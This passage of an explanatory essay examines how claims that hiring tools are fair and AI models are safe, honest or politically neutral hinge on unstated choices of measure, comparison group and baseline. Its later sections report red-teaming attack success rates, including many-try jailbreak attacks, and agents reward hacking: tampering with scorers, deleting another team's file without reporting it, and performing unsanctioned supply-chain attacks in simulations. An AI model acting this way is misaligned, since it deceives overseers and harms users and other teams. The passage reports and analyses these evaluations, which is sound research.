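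Bommasani and colleagues argue that the position is the right legal unit for measuring adverse impact. The 1978 guidelines define adverse impact job by job, and regulators designed them to identify individual employers that discriminate. Rates pooled across 156 employers are of little use for that. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a vendor could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

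This is a good argument about what the guidelines require. The pooled figure still isn't wrong, since someone might want to know how often pymetrics recommends Black applicants overall. The results by position also don't show that any employer acted illegally. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

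Impact ratios can also be calculated for groups of positions, such as occupations. For computing and mathematical jobs as a group, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.81, which passes the 0.8 threshold, yet 15 of the 48 positions in that group show adverse impact on Black applicants before correction. Grouping jobs by occupation hides adverse impact almost everywhere. Among the named occupations, only architecture and engineering has ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants.

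Even "the overall impact ratio" has two meanings here. Dividing the pooled rates gives 0.90 for Black applicants. The "aggregate impact ratio" that Bommasani and colleagues report is an average across positions, which is 0.84. Both pass, but only the pooled ratio would pass if the threshold were 0.85.

### Groups, missing data and repeated tests

The impact ratio compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, which can be a different group at each position. White applicants have the highest rate in the pooled data, but another group has a higher rate at some positions, which is how 17 positions can show adverse impact on white applicants. A tester who always used white applicants as the comparison group would miss the adverse impact at those 17 positions.

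How finely the tester divides people matters even more. When Bommasani and colleagues tested by sex alone, they found that 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women. When they divided applicants by both sex and race, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. A vendor that reported only the test by sex could truthfully say it had found almost no adverse impact on women.

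Bommasani and colleagues left out the applicants who did not state their race, about 60% of the total. They had no names to guess from and chose not to estimate race in any other way. They also tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect both gaps to make their totals too low, because they could not count some affected applicants or test some affected positions. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants, fewer than half of the 1,746.

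The difference between 17.6% and 10.6% comes from a correction for repeated testing. Someone who runs hundreds of tests will get some alarming results by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which raises the standard of evidence so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. They treat the corrected figure as their main result but say the uncorrected one may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers. An investigator who looks at one job has run only one test, but the corrected figure is better for a statement about the vendor's whole business.

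Developers also have to choose which people to test a model on. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it, and in a study the company funded, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected had been built under a constraint against adverse impact. Those checks took place during training, and real applicants may differ from the people in the training data, so a model can pass the checks and still fail in use. A vendor's claim that it tests every model for adverse impact is therefore incomplete unless the vendor also identifies the people it tested on.

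### What the tool predicts

Most of the criteria in the previous section compare predictions with an outcome, Y. A developer can satisfy one of them perfectly and still treat people badly if Y is a poor measure of what matters. The best-known example comes from US healthcare, where hospitals and insurers use software to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program of this kind, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

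The assumption holds for patients in general but fails in comparisons between Black and white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. At any given risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

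The score was roughly calibrated as a prediction of cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. A developer who disclosed that it was "calibrated by race" would have been right about cost, but many readers would have taken the claim to be about health. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Among the patients the models ranked as most in need, about 14% were Black when the target was total cost and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled the share, even though the patients and the fairness criterion stayed the same.

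The pymetrics models have a similar weakness. Their target is resemblance to current employees whom the employer selects. That may be a reasonable way to find good workers, but a reader told that a model identifies "suitable" applicants is unlikely to guess that this is what "suitable" means. The four-fifths test ignores Y, so it cannot detect a poor target.

### Which stage to measure

Hiring usually takes several steps, and a tester can compare groups at any of them. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, which returns a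 list of profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire.

Measured from one end to the other, the process appears even-handed. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. The shortlisting stage gives a different picture once Galdón-Clavell separates the vacancies by pay and hours:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
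|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women are shortlisted at less than four-fifths of the men's rate for middle-salary and full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell treats 0.8 as a benchmark rather than a legal test, since neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a number. The middle-salary ratio narrowly misses the benchmark and would have met it if the agency had shortlisted 7.6% of women for those jobs. The middle-salary gap is statistically significant (p < 0.001), even after a strict correction for as many as 50 comparisons. It is also about the same size as the gap for the highest-salary jobs, where the ratio meets the benchmark.

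Some exclusions don't appear in any selection rate. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contain none of them at any stage. A tester therefore can't calculate a selection rate for them, and can detect their absence only by comparing the data with the city's population. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that an age limit in the dataset or data cleaning may be the cause.

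The choice of period also matters. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so data from the two years could support opposite claims. The agency's overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%. If women's rate had stayed at the same fraction of men's, that fall alone would have cut the gap to just over three points. Women's relative position therefore seems to have improved, though less than the raw gap suggests.

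The audit can't identify who or what caused the differences. TalentClue's ranking method is secret, analysts kept no record of their search terms, and 24% of the records do not give the candidate's gender. The data also omit qualifications and experience, so the audit could not measure whether equally qualified people were treated equally, as the second tester did in the hiring example. Galdón-Clavell could test only the conceptions of fairness that the agency's records allowed.

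### Choosing a test after seeing the results

A developer could make all the choices above in good faith, but could also run a dozen tests and publish only the one that the system passes. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. Unlike those researchers, a company usually hopes for a result that shows no significant discrimination.

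Meding and Hagendorff describe two ways a developer can manipulate a fairness test. In the first, the developer keeps one measure and adds or drops the characteristics on which to compare people. To show how chance helps, they simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no traits and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time for everyone. Although they had built in no bias, some traits showed large gaps and others none, so anyone could make the algorithm look biased or fair by choosing the right trait. In the second, the developer keeps the characteristic and searches for a convenient measure.

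Meding and Hagendorff then tried both on a US survey of medical spending, with a simple model that predicted how much patients would use health services. They compared Black and white patients on 12 measures. Eight suggested bias against Black patients and four against white patients, so an engineer could choose a measure to support either conclusion.

For the first form, they recommend a correction for repeated tests, as in the pymetrics study. The survey contained 134 yes-or-no characteristics, so they divided the usual 5% significance level by 134. Before the correction, the racial gaps in selection rates, error rates and true positive rates were all significant. Afterwards, by the figures in their table, only the gap in selection rates was. (Their text names the error rate instead.)

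This remedy has a drawback that Meding and Hagendorff do not discuss at length. A correction makes discrimination harder to find, and a developer who wants to find none can exploit that. Adding 133 characteristics that nobody asked about, such as whether a patient is widowed, makes a real racial gap less likely to count as significant. The correction is reliable only if the tests are chosen honestly, so they have to be chosen before anyone looks at the data, as Meding and Hagendorff recommend. They also suggest that researchers register their plans in advance, as many psychologists and medical researchers now do.

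Meding and Hagendorff have less to offer against the second form of fairness hacking, in which developers select a favourable fairness measure, because statistics cannot determine which measure is appropriate. They want developers to choose a measure beforehand and justify it, perhaps from a theory of justice. They are wary of publishing results for every measure, since the results will contradict each other, but accept that doing so can expose hidden moral assumptions. A developer who publishes them all should explain why it dismissed the unfavourable ones. Outsiders will seldom be able to prove that anyone cheated. Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute perhaps the most famous case of fairness hacking, but they cannot say that either side did it on purpose.

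*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) showed that a developer can get a different fairness score without changing the measure. The study used US census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance, and measured fairness between racial groups by the equalized odds difference. This is the largest gap between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. It ranges from 0, the best score, to 1, the worst.

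Their method, multiverse analysis, comes from psychology. The analyst lists every decision that could reasonably have gone another way, writes down the options for each, and runs the analysis for every combination. Simson and colleagues listed nine decisions about building the model, such as whether to leave out race as a predictor, how to group ages, and where to set the cutoff. These gave 61,440 models. They then listed three decisions about testing a finished model:

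- whether to compare each racial group separately or to compare white people with everyone else
- whether to leave certain small groups out of the test
- which people to test on, with seven options such as everyone, only citizens, or only residents of Los Angeles

The three decisions give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to test each model, and about 1.7 million scores in all. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues looked closely at one model whose scores varied by a typical amount. It scored 0.638 when they tested it on everyone with each group kept separate, and 0, a perfect score, under another of the 28 tests.

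These numbers overstate how much honest testers would disagree. The measure depends on the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the data. With so few people, one or two predictions can move a group's error rate from 0 to 1. Some of the 28 tests also use practices that Simson and colleagues strongly discourage, such as leaving out small groups. But that would not deter a dishonest developer, and a reader who sees only "equalized odds difference: 0" cannot tell which test produced it.

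The developer can publish the whole set of scores so that readers can see whether the reported score is typical or the most favorable of 28. The analysis also shows which decisions matter, and so which ones most need disclosing. In the census example, the most influential decision in building the model was how to split the data into training and testing sets, which few people would think to mention. By itself, this decision accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness scores, and its interaction with the cutoff accounted for another 31.3%. The developer doesn't have to run every combination, since a random 1% of them was enough to identify the most important decisions.

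The developer still draws up the list of decisions and can leave out an awkward one. If pymetrics had published a multiverse analysis that varied the cutoff, the groups and the years but always pooled the positions, its readers would have seen a wide range of scores and still missed the result that Bommasani and colleagues found. But they could have asked why the list did not include the unit of analysis.

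## What claims of safety and neutrality in general-purpose models measure

A hiring tool does one job, so its testers know what kind of event to count. The general-purpose language models behind ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on any subject, write software, and work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their developers claim that these models refuse harmful requests, lack certain dangerous capabilities, do not cheat, and treat political views evenly. To test these claims, testers have to invent cases, usually in the form of a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

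Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the people who build benchmarks define what they are measuring. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the property in question. The reviewers judged 52.2% of the definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, which means that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one. Together the figures imply that about 22% of the benchmarks had no definition, 37% had a contested one and 41% had one that most people would accept. (In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues give the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, which would change the last two numbers.)

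Benchmarks of alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches what people want, often had contested definitions. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of all the papers reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Coding the papers required judgment, and two reviewers who each read a sample of 46 papers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it is indirect evidence about the tests that companies now run on their own models.

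### Harmful requests and successful attacks

Evidence that a model refuses harmful requests usually comes from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Testers often summarize the results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. (Their first author also derived the identity behind the COMPAS dispute.)

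On their account, a success rate is an estimate of a probability, and that probability has no meaning until someone specifies three things:

- a success criterion, s, which determines whether a response to a request is undesirable
- a distribution of harmful requests, 𝒟
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and may do

An experimenter cannot use the criterion s or the distribution 𝒟 directly, so a judge J, which may be a person but is often another language model, stands in for s, and a finite list of requests stands in for 𝒟. Two success rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of probability and each estimates it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity.

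A criterion can be exact but useless. For example, if a tester defined an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", every judge would agree on the score. Most studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, a more sensible but disputed definition under which a model that refused every request would be perfectly safe.

The number of tries can matter more than anything else. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. For the older method, the researchers judged one response to each request. For their own, they collected 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the most promising one passed. Suppose a model complies with some request only once in a hundred tries. The chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is then

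1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

so the request counts as a near-certain success on one measure and a near-certain failure on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one.

They also ran their own test on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods and collected 50 responses to each unaltered request. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best method in the earlier comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of elaborate attacks came from the number of tries.

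A reader also can't work out the many-try rate from the one-try rate. Suppose model A always complies with two of ten harmful requests and never with the other eight, while model B complies with each of the ten one time in five. Both have a one-try success rate of 20%, but after 50 tries at each request, A's rate is still 20% and B's is almost 100%. Which model is safer depends on whether attackers can keep trying, so a developer that blocks accounts after a few attempts might reasonably prefer the one-try figure.

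Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, explicitly reports biological misuse as the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. That chance is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt on Astra had an independent 2.9% chance, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The real odds are probably lower, because a model may refuse some requests every time. In one set of results from its public competitions, Gray Swan counted each message as an attempt. Participants succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

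The list of requests is another source of error. The 160 requests in the earlier comparison were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without any attack, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them, and in some categories with more than 80%. This compliance did not always show that a model was unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the list included questions that no reasonable reading of the policies forbids a model to answer, such as how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported its highest success rate, over 80% on two OpenAI models, in that category.

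Judges also make mistakes, and they may make more of them with one model than with another. If the true success probability is α, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, with harmful responses counted as positive. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. These are the numbers, with the judge's error rates worked out from the formula:

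| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses that it flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge is stricter with it. In a similar real case, researchers noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, an error they rarely saw with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report a judge's error rates separately for each system. They also found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code, so readers often can't tell whether two rates are comparable.

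### Dangerous capabilities

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests for help. Claims about dangerous capability concern how much help the model could give if it did not refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework with capability thresholds for biological weapons, and each commits to strengthening its safeguards when a model reaches one.

These thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers, and they differ. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its lower threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help for similar novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with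 the tools available in 2021. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale in reference scenarios. A trained biologist with few resources is not a novice, so a model that helped only such people might reach Google DeepMind's threshold and not the other two.

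The measured increase also depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical trial, 5% of novices complete a harmless stand-in task with the tools of 2021, 15% with the tools available today, and 18% with a new model. The model adds 13 percentage points over OpenAI's 2021 baseline and 3 over a current one. A developer could call the 13 points meaningful and the 3 points negligible without disputing the data. An advantage of the older baseline is that it can reveal a large increase that builds up over a series of models, each slightly more helpful than the last.

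The companies' higher thresholds involve more skilled users or new weapons. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. In 2025 Anthropic defined its higher threshold mainly by the user. It covered a model that could substantially boost a moderately resourced state program, for example by helping to design novel weapons. By 2026 Anthropic distinguished its two thresholds by the weapon, with the lower one covering non-novel chemical and biological weapons and the higher one covering novel ones.

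In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), a document on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which concerns novel biological weapons. A model below that threshold could still give novices significant help with known weapons. Someone who hears only that Mythos 5.2 "did not cross the biology threshold" could easily miss this and conclude that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

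"Reached" can also mean either that a company has shown that a model has a capability or only that it has failed to rule the capability out. Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, without having determined that the model had reached the threshold. "Not crossed" may likewise mean that the tests excluded the capability or that they did not find it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

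### Misconduct by agents

Gray Swan's tracker also tests for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) uses "cheating" to cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Many people would call this careless but might hesitate to call it cheating, since the agent freed the space without deceiving any scoring system.

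Other testers use narrower definitions. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts behavior as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of the test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. By that definition, deleting the file is cheating only if the agent's instructions had put it off limits. NIST, the US standards agency, has a category called solution contamination, for agents that solve a task with information the test's designers did not intend them to have. Deleting the file would not fall into that category.

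Even with a fixed definition, testers can look for cheating in different ways. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used three methods on programming tasks: extra tests the agent had not seen, a language model as judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added little. AISI also uses a language model to review what agents did, and describes its rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. NIST warns that its counts show what its current tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

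Reported cheating rates also use different denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports cheating in 37.1% of successful runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. It contrasts this with earlier audits, in which NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so 15.4% of all runs ended in a pass that involved cheating. That figure is fairer to compare with NIST's 0.3%, which is a share of all logs, and it is still about 50 times as large. The remaining difference could come from the models, the tasks, the definition of cheating or the method of detection.

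The measured rate of cheating probably depends partly on how the tester defines it. Kouremetis counted a search for published solutions as cheating even in the baseline condition, where the prompt didn't forbid it. With the strictest instructions, the models' propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. A tester who counts only breaches of explicit rules would have no reason to count the baseline searches, while one who thinks an agent should know not to search without being told would count them all.

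A low rate may also depend on how hard the tasks are. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made cheating harder cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is weak evidence about how the model behaves when an honest solution is very hard to find.

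AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a less favorable result for OpenAI. An earlier version of the same model took unauthorized actions in simulated cybersecurity exercises more often than its predecessors had. This does not contradict Gray Swan's result, because the versions and tests differ, but the claim that "OpenAI's agents behave best" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of misconduct.

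Psychologists have a way to check whether several tests measure one property, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to language models. Scores on tests of the same property should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other properties (discriminant validity). Gray Swan's own results give some reason to doubt that "good behavior" is a single property. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating, but Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in material the agents were reading.

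The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is still real, because the two models faced the same scenarios under the same definition. Smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place among the leaders could be due to chance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more general worry that developers' training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to reduce that risk. Cotra also observes that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute, and the competing definitions of cheating are an example.

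### Political neutrality

In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measure of political bias, five weeks apart. A US executive order that July had targeted "woke" AI in government, though how companies could comply was unclear, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) both use a language model as the grader and both concentrate on US politics, but they measure different things:

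| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the goal | Objectivity | Even-handedness |
| Test set | About 500 prompts: 100 topics, each with 5 slants | 1,350 pairs of opposed prompts on 150 topics |
| What the grader scores | One response, against a list of faults | Two responses, against each other |
| Main score | 0 (no bias) to 1 | Percentage, with 100% best |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
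| Models | Four from OpenAI | Six from five companies |
| Main result | GPT-5 about 30% less biased than earlier models | Claude 94% and 95%, GPT-5 89% |

OpenAI's grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's political viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user has not asked for that, and refusing to answer without a valid reason. Anthropic's grader checks whether the model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's would score badly.

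OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures can give different verdicts on the same model. A model that matches and intensifies whatever political anger its users express, equally for left and right, would lose points on OpenAI's measure for amplifying their views, but it could do well on Anthropic's because it treats both sides the same. Another model might write calm, accurate essays for anyone who asks, but always write slightly better ones for one party. OpenAI's grader scores one essay at a time and might not mark any of them down, while Anthropic's would compare them and detect the difference. People who care about polarization may worry more about the first model than the second, which may matter more to people who care about elections.

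OpenAI claims that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any signs of political bias. The denominator is all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, and OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. The rate also depends on what counts as a sign of bias. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero for bias, so the count requires a threshold above zero, which OpenAI's post does not give.

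The 30% improvement is easier to interpret. Older models had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 30% reduction would be about 0.03 or 0.04. OpenAI also reports the unflattering finding that emotionally charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than emotionally charged conservative prompts did.

Anthropic chose even-handedness as its main measure, and its own models scored close to the top. It also published two secondary measures, how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused to answer. Different companies did well on different measures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of responses, and xAI's Grok 4 almost never refused. Meta's Llama 4 scored far lower for even-handedness, at 66%, but acknowledged opposing views nearly as often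 as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did (31% and 35%).

The test conditions also differed. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which includes directions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic discloses this and warns that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, so the gap of five or six points between Claude and GPT-5 deserves little weight.

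Anthropic checked its results by having other models grade some of the responses. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Agreement shows that the graders applied the instructions consistently, but they could still both be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes the largest disagreement, over Llama 4, to the meaning of "even-handed". GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether polite evasion counts as bias.

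A third approach leaves the judgment to users. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors asked people how slanted they found models' answers. Stanford's business school reports that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt produced answers that more users trusted. This result and OpenAI's 0.01% figure can both be correct, because an answer can avoid all five faults OpenAI checks for and still seem slanted to a reader. The weakness of this approach is that an accurate answer may also seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts.

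Outside testers have since begun measuring bias too. Gray Swan's tracker includes a benchmark for ideological bias, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic had called for a shared industry standard, while admitting that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that very different measures might give quite different results. Readers can learn more about the 94% figure from that admission than from the number alone.

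### Interpretations that models learn

The people who ran these tests chose their measures, even if they did not always say so. When developers give models written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, perhaps nobody chose an interpretation. In one common method, a language model reads a principle, such as that responses should not be harmful, and judges which of two draft answers follows it better. Developers then train the model on thousands of such judgments. The working meaning of "harmful" comes from these judgments, and the developer may never have written it down.

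*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) compares training a model on written principles with the way legal systems handle unclear rules. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague, as the US Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies. Legislators and agencies can rewrite a rule, judges follow established canons of interpretation, and higher courts review their reasoning in public. Model training has no comparable checks, so the same rule can produce inconsistent behavior.

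He and colleagues tested two ways to make a panel of language models interpret ambiguous rules more consistently. One was to rewrite the rules until the models disagreed less. The other was to leave the rules unchanged and tell the models how to read them, much as a canon of interpretation guides a judge. Both made the panel's judgments more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Consistency matters because users cannot rely on a rule whose meaning varies from one conversation to the next. But the models can agree on an interpretation that the people who wrote the rule would reject, and rewriting a rule that contains a contested word such as "fair" may adopt one side's conception without anyone defending it.

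Disagreement between models can also reveal where a set of principles is unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares twelve leading models' answers to more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which forces a choice between two values. For example, a user might ask for business advice that would be profitable but unkind to employees. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent as elsewhere.

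The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, wording open to several interpretations, and rules too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one. Models from different developers also had different priorities, even when they were trained for similar objectives. A developer can use this method without knowing the right answer to any scenario, because the disagreement shows which passages to clarify.

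The scenarios were built to be difficult, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary users encounter such conflicts. Agreement between models does not prove that a passage is clear, since models trained on similar text may share the same misreading. Counting violations also requires someone to interpret the specification. If a principle is ambiguous, two graders can disagree about whether an answer violates it, just as two models disagreed about what to answer.

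## Whether an unstated interpretation makes a claim misleading

Two hypothetical vendors, Alder and Birch, both sell the hiring tool that recommends 40% of men and 34% of women. Both count a gap of more than five percentage points as unfair. Alder compares only applicants who could do the job well, finds rates of 72% and 75%, and advertises that its tool treats men and women fairly. Birch compares all applicants and tells customers that its tool does not yet meet its fairness standard. Neither company mentions which applicants it compared.

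An employer who wants to select men and women at similar rates sees both statements and buys from Alder. The employer wrongly believes that Alder's tool is fairer than Birch's and that its selection rates are about equal. Yet Alder's statement was true by its own standard, and Birch lost the sale because it applied the test this employer cared about.

People can mislead with true statements. A seller might say that a car has had only one owner and omit that the owner was a driving school. The argument from honesty treats Alder's advertisement in a similar way:

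1. A claim about a contested norm is true on some reasonable interpretations and false on others.
2. Hearers cannot tell which interpretation the speaker means, and many will assume a different one.
3. A speaker who invites people to rely on a claim should not leave them with a false belief that is cheap to prevent.

Therefore the speaker should state the interpretation.

The argument doesn't depend on whether Alder meant to deceive anyone, and it applies only to people who make a claim. A vendor that sells the tool without calling it fair doesn't invite anyone to rely on its fairness. A law requiring every vendor to publish its criteria would therefore need a further justification, such as applicants' interest in knowing how employers judge them.

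### Claims with a value judgment inside them

Researchers in other fields make claims like Alder's. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it meets two conditions. It must be an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation, and the definition of at least one of its variables must presuppose a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment is about what is good for a person.)

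One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists can test this with data, but first they have to decide what well-being is. Some think it is a balance of positive over negative emotions, some think it is satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and others think it is flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. "Our tool reduces discrimination in hiring" is also a mixed claim, because a tester has to decide what counts as discrimination before collecting any data.

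The choice of conception can change the finding. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which reported that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. On those results, whether economic growth promotes well-being depends on which of the two a researcher measures. (Later research that Kahneman coauthored revised the finding about emotions.)

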